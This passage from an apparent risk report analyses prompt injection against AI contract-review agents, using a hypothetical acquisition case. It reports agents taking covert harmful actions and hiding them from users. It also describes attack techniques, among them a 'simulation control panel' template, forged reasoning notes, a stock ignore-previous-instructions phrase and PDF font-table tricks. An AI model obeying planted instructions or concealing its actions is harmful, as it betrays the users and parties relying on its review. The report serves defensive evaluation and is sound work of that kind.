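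Holding an outsider responsible would be even harder. A customer who planted a sentence in a contract three years ago may never have heard of Harrow, and Brightwell may have uploaded the file without knowing the sentence was there. In both court cases, the person who filed the document was responsible for what it contained, but responsibility is less clear in a data room.

Harrow could deal with part of this uncertainty before signing by asking Brightwell to promise in the purchase agreement that no document in the data room contains hidden text addressed to AI systems. If the promise proved false, Harrow might have a claim without showing who wrote the text or why. Brightwell would probably resist promising this about contracts its customers drafted, or would limit the promise to text it knew about. The promise also wouldn't cover the visible sentence, and any cap on what Brightwell must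 repay could leave Harrow with much less than the $24 million it overpaid.

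## How often do current models obey, and has training helped?

The available figures for how often models obey planted text come from competitions and laboratory tests. Known incidents can't provide a rate, because nobody counts the injections that agents ignore. On several of these tests, the best models now carry out a planted instruction in fewer than 1% of attempts, but the result depends heavily on the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from 2026, failed 0.05% of the time against one set of attacks and 3.1% against another.

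### The Gray Swan competition

The most detailed public evidence on indirect injection comes from a three-week competition held by Gray Swan, a company that tests the security of AI systems. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about 3% of the time. Several AI companies helped design the scenarios used to test their own models, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

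Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and let the participant write part of an email, file or web page that the agent would read. In one, a user asked the agent to check for urgent emails, and the participant had to get the agent to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checked whether the agent took the harmful action. In most scenarios, a language model also checked that the agent's reply gave the user no sign of the attack.

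The success rate ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. The final results cover 37 scenarios, after the organisers excluded four from an opening round. Participants succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 scenarios and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools for work such as finance and online shopping (4.8% of attempts) than against coding agents (2.5%). Harrow's agent is closer to the first group.

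These rates understate how often the models took the harmful action, because an attack usually counted only if the agent's reply didn't reveal it. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about half of those also passed the check on its reply. Only 24% of Opus 4.5's harmful actions passed that check, which implies that it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. If Harrow's agent emailed the price limit to a rival and then admitted it, the competition would have scored the attack as a failure even though the rival had learned the limit.

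Other features of the competition made attacks easier than they would be in practice. Participants could see the conversation and the exact action they had to make the agent take, and could watch how it responded before submitting an attack for judging. A supplier who plants text in a contract rarely knows any of that. Most of the models also ran without extended reasoning, the text a model writes to itself before it acts. When Dziemian and colleagues later replayed successful attacks on Kimi K2, 35% worked with reasoning off and 30% with it on.

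Participants also chose which of the anonymised models to attack, so effort was uneven, and a few skilled people had a disproportionate influence on the results. But most models faced a similar number of attackers, and those with more attackers didn't have clearly higher rates, so the differences between models are probably real.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on the models' vulnerability to single-turn attacks, which seems too strong. Each rate is an average over everyone's attempts, including beginners', and a skilled attacker with the same information could do much better than average. Dziemian and colleagues have better grounds for warning against reading the rates as a measure of security in real use.

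### Attacks that carry over to other models

After the competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two others. The 44 that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded on the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model Harrow uses would therefore do best to develop the attack on the most robust model available. Forty-four attacks is a small sample, but attacks on other robust models also transferred better than attacks on weak ones.

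One template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small changes. It presented the conversation as a simulation with its own control panel, so the models treated the planted text as commands from whoever ran the system. Dziemian and colleagues identified 27 strategies. Forged reasoning notes, which Ye and colleagues had studied, had the highest success rate, but it was only 4.3%, barely higher than the rate for telling the model to suppress its doubts.

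A successful attack didn't always work a second time on the same model. On the Claude and GPT models, repeat attempts succeeded at least half the time. So if Harrow's lawyers run a suspicious contract through the agent once and nothing happens, that is weak evidence that the contract is harmless.

More capable models were not reliably better at resisting attacks. Dziemian and colleagues compared attack success rates with scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and found a weak correlation (−0.31) that could easily be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 both scored around 85% on the test, yet attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini and 4.8% against Kimi. This suggests that resistance depends more on how a developer trains a model than on the model's general ability.

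### Newer models

The models in that competition are now old, and most results for their successors come from the companies that make them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test with 1,130 attacks that people had written for 28 new Gray Swan scenarios. The test used attacks that had transferred well between models. Anthropic ran it on its own models and on competitors' models, all with extended reasoning, and estimated how often an attacker would succeed at least once in 15 attempts:

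| Model | Developer | Success within 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 2.0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 5.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 5.9% |
| Muse Spark | Meta | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | OpenAI | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | 43.9% |

A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5 and 3.1% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol.

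Anthropic has an obvious interest in this ranking, but it put Claude at a disadvantage by testing it without the extra safeguards in its products, while competitors' public services may have included some. After the first competition, Gray Swan gave the participating developers the attacks that had beaten their own models. If they trained on those attacks, their newer models may do better on Gray Swan's tests than against unfamiliar attacks.

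A fixed collection of attacks also becomes easier as developers learn from it. For this reason Anthropic uses tests in which the attacker revises the attack. In the coding and computer-use tests, the attacker was Shade, an automated tool from Gray Swan, which made 200 attempts per scenario. In the browser test, professional testers wrote the attacks and there were 10 attempts per scenario. The table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one did, all with extended reasoning:

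| Setting | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Opus 5 with extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 7.03%; 23 of 40 | 0.56%; 13 of 40 | 0.18%; 4 of 40 |
| Computer use | 7.14%; 7 of 14 | 0.54%; 1 of 14 | 0.25%; 1 of 14 |
| Web browser | 31.5%; 81 of 129 | 3.70%; 11 of 129 | 0%; 0 of 129 |

Opus 5 is clearly more robust than Opus 4.8 on these tests. The coding result is weaker evidence than it looks, because Anthropic tested Opus 5 with attacks that Shade had developed against earlier models. An attacker who developed attacks against Opus 5 itself might succeed more often.

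Progress is also hard to follow from one system card to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4.5 reports that, in coding, Shade succeeded on 0.3% of first attempts and on 10% when it had 200 attempts. The later Opus 4.8 did far worse. Either the model had become more vulnerable or Shade had become a better attacker. The second explanation is plausible, since Opus 4.5 with reasoning had resisted every attack in the computer-use test and Anthropic said it would develop stronger attacks.

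The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* because no attacks succeeded in the browser test. That result required "auto mode", in which one check inspects incoming text and another can block a dangerous tool call. Without auto mode, attackers got through in 11 environments. Even with it, about 2% of similar environments could be vulnerable, since the test covered only 129. Anthropic also doesn't describe anyone revising the attacks to get past auto mode.

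Buyers should ask which setting an attack success rate comes from. VentureBeat points out that Anthropic's results for Opus 4.8 differ by an order of magnitude between settings, and that other developers don't break down their results this way. A good overall score for one developer's models can also hide a model that does poorly in one setting. In the browser test without extra safeguards, attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded 29.7% of the time, compared with 0.93% for Sonnet 5, although Mythos 5 is the more capable model.

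Gray Swan began publishing its own comparisons in December 2026. Its prompt injection figure is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon did best, at 2.3% and 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. Neither article gives a figure for Claude Opus 5.5 or for OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6.2 Astra. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% in Anthropic's test would have put it first, so the tracker either left it out or tested it differently from Anthropic.

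Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, did much worse. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL gave way 94.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. A law firm that runs an open model on its own computers keeps client documents away from an outside AI company, but the model may be much easier for someone who wrote one of those documents to steer. Gray Swan says it pays for these public tests itself, though it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 measures with Nvidia.

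### What happens when an attacker tries again?

If an attack succeeds with probability p and every attempt is independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

The term (1 − p)ⁿ is the chance that every attempt fails. For Opus 5, with p = 0.002 and n = 15, the formula gives 3.0%. Anthropic measured 2.0%. The gap is wider in other tests:

| Model and test | Who ran it | One attempt | Attempts | Formula | Measured |
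|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, newer Gray Swan attacks | Anthropic | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, same attacks | Anthropic | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same attacks | Anthropic | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan attacks | Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan attacks | Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 4.5, Shade in coding | Anthropic | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 10.0% |

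The older Gray Swan attacks came from a 2025 contest in which 62,000 of 1.8 million attempts against 22 models succeeded (Gray Swan, 2025). The three rates for Opus 4.5 on those attacks are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, which doesn't specify which of two charts in Anthropic's card it used. One chart covers indirect injection and the other adds direct injection and jailbreaks, so the 63% may not be a rate for indirect injection alone.

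Rounding explains much of the gap for Opus 5. A reported 0.2% could be anything from 0.15% to 0.25%, and the formula gives between 2.2% and 3.7% for that range. Rounding can't explain the larger gaps, which arise mainly because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others, so successful attacks cluster in the easier ones.

In one extreme case, Opus 5's computer-use test, all the successful attacks were in one of the 14 scenarios. Shade made 2,800 attempts, or 200 per scenario, and about 15 (0.54%) succeeded. The success rate was therefore about 7.5% in that one scenario and zero in the other 13. If every attempt had had the same 0.54% chance of success, attacks would probably have succeeded in about nine of the 14 scenarios.

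More generally, if scenario i has success rate pᵢ, the average chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is the mean of 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ over all the scenarios. This can't exceed the result of putting the average rate into the formula, because further attempts add nothing in scenarios that an attacker has already broken or can't break.

The formula can also underestimate an attacker's chances, because an attacker who learns from each failure may do better on the fiftieth attempt than on the first. In the Gray Swan competition, successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts throughout, so participants as a group neither ran out of working attacks nor got much better at finding them.

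These rates can replace the invented 5% in the earlier calculation of Harrow's leaked price limit. As before, assume that a leak escapes notice 60% of the time and costs up to $15 million. A single attempt at Opus 5's 0.2% would give an expected loss of up to:

0.002 × 0.6 × $15 million = $18,000

With 15 attempts, the loss would be up to $180,000 for Opus 5 and $1.8 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. Assuming 15 attempts is generous to the attacker, because 15 planted passages are easier to notice than one. A customer who planted a paragraph in a contract three years ago may get only one attempt, whereas Brightwell could put different wordings in 15 documents.

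The clustering makes even these figures uncertain. Harrow's task might resemble the 13 scenarios that Shade couldn't break or the one where it succeeded 7.5% of the time, and Harrow can't tell which from the average rate. Harrow would learn more by testing attacks on its own agent with contracts like Brightwell's.

### How developers train models to resist

To train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, developers give it examples in which messages of different rank conflict. If a tool result contains an order that the user didn't request, they reward the model for completing the user's task as though the order were absent. *PIPETTE*, a paper on defending agents, notes that OpenAI trained gpt-oss-20b this way. That small model still obeyed 26% of the ordinary attacks in Ye and colleagues' experiment, so the method does not guarantee a low rate.

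Spotlighting, which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2024, changes the model's input rather than the model itself. The program marks all untrusted text, for example by putting an unusual character between the words, and the developer instructs the model not to obey marked text. Harrow could use this with a commercial model that it can't retrain. But the model still has to follow the developer's instructions over any in the marked text.

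StruQ combines marking with training. The program puts the trusted request and the untrusted data in separate sections divided by reserved markers, and it deletes any copies of those markers from the data so that an attacker can't forge the boundary. Developers then train the model on examples where the data section contains an instruction and the correct answer ignores it. The model might still obey an instruction that is plainly inside the data section.

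SecAlign gives the model a pair of answers to each injected example. The safe answer s does the user's task, and the unsafe answer u obeys the injection. Training then reduces this quantity, called the loss:

L = −log σ(β[log(p(s)/p₀(s)) − log(p(u)/p₀(u))])

Here p is the probability the model now gives to an answer, and p₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how strongly training reacts to differences between p and p₀. The loss falls as the safe answer becomes more likely, and the unsafe one less likely, than before training. StruQ trains the model only on safe answers, whereas SecAlign also uses unsafe answers as examples to avoid.

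Meta entered a model trained with SecAlign in the Gray Swan competition. Participants attacked it successfully more often than they did the Claude and GPT models, and their successes rose faster after several thousand attempts, perhaps because they had found an approach they could reuse. The competition did not include the same model without SecAlign, so it can't show how much the training helped.

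### Why good scores on old attacks can mislead

Researchers often test such defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. It has 97 tasks in simulated settings such as an office and a bank, and 629 test cases that each combine a task with an attacker's goal. Software checks whether the agent finished the user's task and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Both checks are needed because an agent that refused all work would pass the security check but be useless to Harrow.

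A defence can score very well on AgentDojo if it faces only the standard attacks, though researchers can add their own. GPT-5.6 Luna resisted all 40 AgentDojo cases in Chang and colleagues' test. In Anthropic's test with newer attacks, Luna was the weakest model listed, with attacks succeeding within 15 attempts 43.9% of the time. Although the two tests allowed different numbers of attempts, it would be a mistake to conclude from the first that Luna was safe.

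*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest case against relying on known attacks to test defences. It tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting, StruQ, a version of SecAlign and several filters, with attacks designed for each one. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

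The attacks all worked by trying a prompt, measuring how close it came to succeeding and revising it. Some used the model's internal calculations to find which changes in wording would help. Others used reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, or had a language model suggest and improve prompts. The researchers also recruited people to attack the defences by hand. The defences had all been tested by their designers against attackers who did not adapt to them.

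This is good reason to distrust a near-zero rate from a fixed set of attacks, but it does not show that a model such as Opus 5 would obey 90% of the time. The attackers knew which defence they faced and had many attempts. They targeted add-on defences and models from 2025 or earlier. The 90% is also the share of test cases in which an attack eventually succeeded, so the comparable figure for Opus 5 in coding is 13 scenarios out of 40, or 33%, rather than 0.56%. Even that comparison may make Opus 5 look safer than it is, because Shade had not practised on it. *The Attacker Moves Second* also did not test designs that stop an agent from taking a harmful action even when it obeys.

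### Training against automated attackers

Developers have responded by adding an attacker that adapts to the training. OpenAI's GPT-Red sends an attack, studies the response and tries again. The Hacker News' *OpenAI’s GPT-Red Automates Prompt Injection Testing to Harden GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) describes how OpenAI trains it together with several defending models. OpenAI rewards GPT-Red when an attack works and the defenders when they resist the attack and complete their original task, so they can't earn the reward by refusing everything. As the defenders improve, GPT-Red has to find new attacks, which the defenders then train on. The practice scenarios include fraudulent payment instructions and the theft of internal files.

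OpenAI rebuilt Gray Swan's competition and used GPT-Red to attack GPT-5.1 in scenarios that GPT-Red had not trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of them, while human attackers succeeded in only a small share, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-Red beat human red teamers on a prompt injection test* (2026). The 84% is a share of scenarios, so it isn't comparable with the competition's rates per attempt.

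OpenAI also used GPT-Red to attack an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red got the real agent to cut one item's price to $0.50, list an expensive item at the same price and cancel another customer's order. This weakens the argument that real attackers can't rehearse. If Harrow's law firm used a widely sold legal AI product, a rival might be able to buy the same product and practise on it.

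OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier on its hardest test of direct injection. GPT-Red's direct attacks now succeed 0.05% of the time. Forged reasoning notes worked against GPT-5.1 more than 95% of the time but work against Sol less than 10% of the time. OpenAI also reports no loss of ability and no increase in unnecessary refusals.

Anthropic's test of indirect injection found almost no improvement. Attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 20.8% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's figures don't contradict this. It reports scores above 97% on several indirect tests, which means a failure rate below 3%, and Anthropic measured 3.1% for a single attempt. The sixfold improvement was on direct injection, and the 0.05% is for attacks by the same system that Sol had trained against. A model may become very good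 at resisting one attacker without becoming equally good at resisting injections written by other people.

Smaller developers can train models in a similar way. In *SecPO* (2026), one language model proposes several injections for each training example, the model in training responds to them, and another language model scores how far each response obeyed the injection. The method keeps the best injection for each example and repeats the search before training on the results. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 18 hours on 16 Nvidia H200 chips. OpenAI, by contrast, used as much computing power for GPT-Red as for some of its largest training jobs after a model's initial training.

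Finding more attacks does not guarantee a better defence, because a model can learn to recognise the attacker's style, as Ye and colleagues' results suggest, or to refuse whenever a document contains anything like an instruction. Refusing also prevents an injection, so *PIPETTE* (2026) measures usefulness alongside resistance. It also compares training methods on the same collection of attacks, which separates the effect of the training method from that of the search for attacks. To test more fairly whether the model has learned something general, it trains on one benchmark and tests on AgentDojo and another benchmark, with none of their tasks or attacker goals in the training data.

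Training has probably helped a great deal. Attack success rates fell sharply between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 on the same tests, and models of similar ability from different developers differ widely in how well they resist. But developers change many things between models and rarely publish a version without the security training for comparison, so the size of the effect is unclear.

All of these tests also mainly measure whether a model follows an instruction it should ignore, so they are most relevant to Harrow's leaked price limit. They are much less informative about the false statement that could hide the change-of-control clause, because a model trained to treat documents as information could still accept the statement as true.

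## Can a filter find instructions planted in a contract?

Besides relying on its agent's own resistance, Harrow could add a guard, a separate classifier or model that checks text for prompt injection before the agent uses it. Most guards are small models that cost little to run, and Harrow could add one without changing the agent. The guard gives each passage a score between 0 and 1, and software flags the passage if the score is above a threshold, usually 0.5.

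Contracts are hard to filter because they are full of legitimate commands. Some clauses now even instruct AI reviewers for innocent reasons. A filter that flags every command will flag most contracts.

Harrow also can't throw away a suspicious contract. If a guard blocked the contract with Brightwell's $12 million customer, the change-of-control clause would stay off the issues list, just as if an attack had succeeded. The attack can also succeed with one false answer on the list, without any unusual tool call.

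### Eleven guards and 1,193 contracts

In November 2026, Heimann and colleagues at the contract-review company Ivo AI published false-positive rates for guards on legal contracts. They had found no earlier published rates. They tested eleven openly available guards on 683 private commercial contracts and on the 510 public contracts in CUAD, a collection of agreements that companies filed with the US securities regulator.

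They split each contract into passages, usually of 512 tokens, and counted the whole contract as flagged if any passage scored above 0.5. This makes false alarms add up. The median contract had 13 passages, so if each clean passage had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance for the whole contract would be:

1 − 0.99¹³ = 0.12

To measure detection, they took 60 contracts from each set and added 14 short texts to each contract, one at a time. Nine were attacks that told an AI reviewer how to answer a question about service levels, such as guaranteed response times. Some of these attacks were crude orders to ignore earlier instructions, while others looked like drafting notes or ordinary clauses. Three texts were scope claims, such as a statement that lawyers had already approved the terms on service levels. The last two were harmless: a standard clause about notices and a request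 that AI reviewers mention the contract's effective date.

Their main measure, paired AUC, compares each altered contract with its own original. It is in effect the share of pairs in which the guard gives the altered version a higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking 1. The nine attacks made 540 pairs in each set. In this table, the first figure in each cell is for the private contracts and the second for the public ones:

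| Guard | Clean contracts flagged | Paired AUC, attacks | Paired AUC, harmless texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 92.39%; 100% | 0.681; 0.563 | 0.354; 0.463 |
| deepset | 91.36%; 100% | 0.828; 0.588 | 0.717; 0.567 |
| TestSavant | 78.62%; 78.04% | 0.476; 0.646 | 0.442; 0.567 |
| ProtectAI v2 | 60.61%; 42.55% | 0.369; 0.519 | 0.358; 0.500 |
| Prompt Guard 1 | 17.42%; 6.08% | 0.702; 0.652 | 0.546; 0.475 |
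| Horizon Labs | 15.37%; 11.76% | 0.898; 0.888 | 0.833; 0.729 |
| PIGuard | 8.64%; 11.96% | 0.700; 0.795 | 0.533; 0.546 |
| Wolf Defender | 4.98%; 4.12% | 0.648; 0.682 | 0.442; 0.458 |
| Prompt Guard 2, larger | 1.02%; 0.20% | 0.729; 0.656 | 0.625; 0.525 |
| ProtectAI v1 | 0.59%; 2.35% | 0.504; 0.506 | 0.500; 0.479 |
| Prompt Guard 2, smaller | 0%; 0% | 0.513; 0.493 | 0.550; 0.504 |

The guards with the most false alarms are useless here because they flag nearly everything. The smaller Prompt Guard 2 never raised a false alarm, but it ranked attacked contracts above clean ones no better than chance.

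Horizon Labs' guard, which its developers trained on attacks planted in documents, appears to be the best apart from the comparison in the last two columns. On the private contracts, it gave a higher score to 90% of the attacked versions, but also to 83% of the versions with a harmless addition. It was largely detecting that someone had added text, which is little help in a data room full of edited contracts.

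Heimann and colleagues also wrote a simple filter that searches for five patterns of stock attack phrases. It flagged two of the 683 private contracts and none of the public ones, and it caught two of the nine attacks, or 22.2%. No guard had both fewer false alarms and a higher detection rate. With thresholds set to allow a 1% false-positive rate, the best guard caught 38.0% of attacks on the private contracts and 31.5% on the public ones. The simple filter isn't a good defence either, since an attacker can get past it by avoiding a few well-known phrases.

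All the guards failed on scope claims. DistilBERT and deepset flagged them, but only because they flagged almost any text. Of the other nine guards, only Prompt Guard 1 flagged any of the three claims presented alone, and it flagged just one. When that claim was inside a contract, Prompt Guard 1 flagged it 2% of the time, the same rate as for the harmless texts. Heimann and colleagues note that developers designed the guards to find instructions, not claims.

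### Why guards react to the wording

To find out what the guards were responding to, Heimann and colleagues built 504 sentences by combining different purposes, topics and styles, which let them change the wording of an instruction while keeping its purpose the same. A stock phrase about ignoring previous instructions raised the average score from the larger Prompt Guard 2 from 0.04 to 0.94. A standard legal opening, "Notwithstanding any other provision hereof", raised ProtectAI v2's average from 0.54 to almost 1, which may help explain why that guard flagged so many clean contracts.

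Whether the instruction was harmful or harmless mattered much less. Wolf Defender distinguished the two best, flagging harmful instructions 28 percentage points more often than harmless ones. Horizon Labs' guard flagged harmless instructions slightly more often than harmful ones. Seven of the eleven guards also scored an instruction lower when it named an AI system as its reader, even though a clause that tells an AI reviewer what to conclude deserves more suspicion than one addressed to the parties.

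Some guards had apparently learned to recognise a few phrases rather than the purpose behind them. ProtectAI v1 flagged 29 of 280 harmful sentences, and 28 of those told the reviewer to leave something out. Heimann and colleagues also had GPT-6 Astra Light write new attacks without showing it their own. ProtectAI v1 and PIGuard did much worse on the new attacks than on the original ones.

The surrounding text can also hide an attack that a guard would otherwise detect. A guard gives a whole passage one score, and a 50-token attack makes up only a tenth of a 512-token passage, so the ordinary contract language around it can bring the score below the threshold. ProtectAI v1 detected three of the four cruder attacks on their own, but flagged only 2% of the contracts that contained them.

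Shorter passages might reduce this dilution, but they would also cause more false alarms. Prompt Guard 1 flagged clean fragments of 64 tokens far more often than those of 96 tokens, and dividing a contract into more passages gives a guard more chances to flag one wrongly. Shorter passages also wouldn't help with an attack that the guard can't detect at all. No guard that left most clean contracts unflagged detected more than two of the five attacks written in the style of a contract, even when the attack stood alone.

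*Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) reports similar results on a different kind of text. It tested fifteen guards on the outputs of simulated agent tools and on BIPIA, an established set of injected documents. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, which resembles its training data, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. Its training data also included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in another test, but as short prompts. Having trained on those instructions didn't help PIGuard detect them inside tool outputs, where it caught 52.1% of the attacks it had trained on and 55.8% of the others.

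Horizon Labs' guard did best in both of Liu's agent tests, catching 82.2% and 100% of attacks with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless outputs. But it flagged more than one in ten clean contracts in the study by Heimann and colleagues. So a buyer such as Harrow can't rely on a guard's scores on other material when choosing one for contracts.

Even a test on contracts may not be specific enough. When Heimann and colleagues changed the subject of the attacks from service levels to confidentiality, ProtectAI v2's paired AUC rose from 0.369 to 0.765, while deepset's fell from 0.828 to 0.631. Given these shifts, it's hard to predict how any of the guards would do on a question about change of control, which they didn't test.

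### A language model as the guard

A general language model can do better because its user can describe what an attack is meant to do. Heimann and colleagues told two Claude models to flag a passage only if it met two criteria, one about whom the instruction targets and the other about the effect it would have. Claude Opus 4.8 had a paired AUC of 1.000 on both the private and the public contracts, so it ranked the attacked version above the original in all 540 pairs in each set. The cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.982 on the private contracts and 0.969 on the public ones.

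In at least 80% of contracts, Haiku wrongly flagged the harmless request to mention the effective date. Heimann and colleagues therefore had Haiku read everything and Opus check only what Haiku flagged. On the private contracts, this cascade caught 90.0% of attacks and raised no false alarms, even on the harmless request. It cost less than a sixth as much as running Opus on everything. They also tried accepting Haiku's flags only when it reported at least 95% confidence, but this caught fewer attacks (84.4%) and still flagged the harmless request 65% of the time.

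In a cascade, Opus can't recover an attack that Haiku has missed. The cascade may also be a poor choice for scope claims. Both models caught some of these, but Haiku caught more, so Opus would presumably overrule some of Haiku's correct flags. If Harrow cared most about scope claims, it might do better to send Haiku's flags straight to a lawyer and accept more false alarms.

A language model's success as a filter also depends on the question it is asked. Liu asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, whether a tool output tried to make the assistant do something its user hadn't requested. At a 1% false-positive rate, the model caught 69% of one kind of code attack but only 1% of attacks that changed the answer to the user's own question. A planted contract clause usually tries to change that answer, so a prompt that asks only about unrequested actions could miss it.

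Opus's perfect score warrants caution. Heimann and colleagues wrote both the attacks and the two-part test, and their employer would benefit if buyers concluded that ordinary guards fail and language models work. They did publish the attacks and use one public set of contracts, so others can check the results. But they covered only English-language US contracts and used 60 from each set for the attacks. They also had nobody revise the attacks to get past Opus, and such revision has defeated many earlier defences. The screening model also reads the hostile text, so an attacker could try to mislead it.

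### False alarms among 6,000 documents

Suppose that all 6,000 documents in Brightwell's data room are clean and resemble the private contracts in the study. Prompt Guard 1, with a false-positive rate of 17.42%, would flag:

6,000 × 0.1742 ≈ 1,045

Haiku, at 1.67%, would flag about 100 files. If a lawyer needed five minutes for each flagged file, Prompt Guard 1 would create about 87 hours of work and Haiku about eight. Lawyers using Prompt Guard 1 would also have to find any real attacks among about a thousand false alarms, and people who see that many tend to stop looking closely.

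A filter that raised no false alarms on 683 clean contracts could still raise some in Brightwell's data room. If its true false-alarm rate is r, the chance of seeing none in that test is (1 − r)⁶⁸³. That chance is still 5% when r is 0.44%, a rate that would produce about 26 false alarms in the data room.

The uncertainty is probably larger for the language models. Heimann and colleagues say the false-positive rates cover every contract, but no whole number of contracts out of 683 gives Haiku's rate of 1.67%, and none out of 510 gives its 5.00% on the public set. Both rates match a sample of 60, with one and three contracts wrongly flagged, so they may have run the language models only on the 60 contracts they used for the attacks. If Opus's rate of zero also comes from 60 contracts, its true rate could be as high as 4.9%, which would mean about 290 of Brightwell's files wrongly flagged.

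Missed attacks matter more to Harrow than wasted hours. If three contracts contained planted instructions and the cascade had an independent 90% chance of catching each, it would have a 27% chance of missing at least one. Heimann and colleagues recommend that a guard alert a lawyer instead of blocking the document. This would also keep the customer contract in Harrow's review after a false alarm.

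### Would a scope claim mislead the agent?

Whether a guard notices a scope claim matters only if the claim changes the agent's answer. Heimann and colleagues measured detection but did not test whether the planted texts would mislead a reviewing model. In *A Judge Found Hidden Instructions for AI in a Court Filing* (2026), the Polish law firm Kancelaria Skarbiec argues that visible contract wording is a greater danger than hidden text, but acknowledges that nobody has measured in a controlled experiment how such wording affects AI reviewers.

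The best indirect evidence comes from *Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026). The researchers asked four models to judge whether another AI agent had completed a task. The models could inspect the files and databases themselves. The researchers then added a sentence falsely stating that an expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict, which overturned up to 40% of the verdicts the models had previously got right.

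Falsely telling the model that an error was present influenced it far more than asking it to check for one. In 67% to 75% of their harmful reversals, the two Claude models had investigated and reached the correct conclusion, then deferred to the supposed expert. A contract clause saying that lawyers have already settled a matter is a similar appeal to authority.

The effect could well be smaller in a contract. Brown and colleagues usually put the note in the model's instructions, and its effect fell by about half when they put it in the middle of the material under review. On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims that work had failed misled the models more than false claims that it had succeeded. A scope claim that hides a bad clause is closer to a false claim of success.

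*Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) gives more direct evidence about commands in legal text. Five open models followed an instruction hidden in the facts of a legal case between 73.3% and 96.4% of the time. These models had at most 70 billion parameters, so Harrow's agent might resist much better, but the result shows that a legal setting does not by itself protect a model.

### Comparing the file with the page

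Heimann and colleagues did not test attacks that use bare false statements or text that the file's formatting hides from people. Hidden text can be found by comparing the file's text with the visible page, which Murray's PhantomLint does for suspicious passages. In one test, it found all 113 real hidden prompts, but Murray had collected most of the 113 documents by searching for phrases already known from hidden prompts. The tool's default list of ten suspicious phrases includes requests for good reviews and job recommendations, but nothing about contracts.

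Without adding hidden text, an attacker can make a PDF show one sentence on the page while software extracts another. A PDF stores a code for each character. The font determines which shape appears on the page for that code, and a separate table maps the code to the letter that software extracts. Changing the table alters the extracted text but not the page. *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* (Liu and Ming, 2026) describes 25 ways in which a file and its visible page can differ, including this one. Each of the seven commercial AI services tested was exposed to between 12 and 21 of them.

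The differences in those tests were mostly false claims and altered answers, not commands, and the models generally treated them as ordinary facts from the document. In Harrow's case, the page a lawyer reads could show that the customer may end the contract if Brightwell is sold, while the agent receives a sentence giving the customer no such right.

Liu and Ming say the strongest defence is to turn every page into an image and have the model read the images, so it reads what people can see. Harrow would have to confirm that its software always does this. Gemini's web version resisted all 25 techniques in documents of up to 80 pages, but was exposed to 21 of them in a 120-page document, apparently because it had switched to extracting text. It didn't tell the user about the change.

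Harrow should still keep both versions of the text. *CrackedPDFs* (2026) points out that character recognition alone may miss hidden content in the file. Hidden text can't mislead an agent that reads the page image, but comparing the two versions could show that someone had tried.

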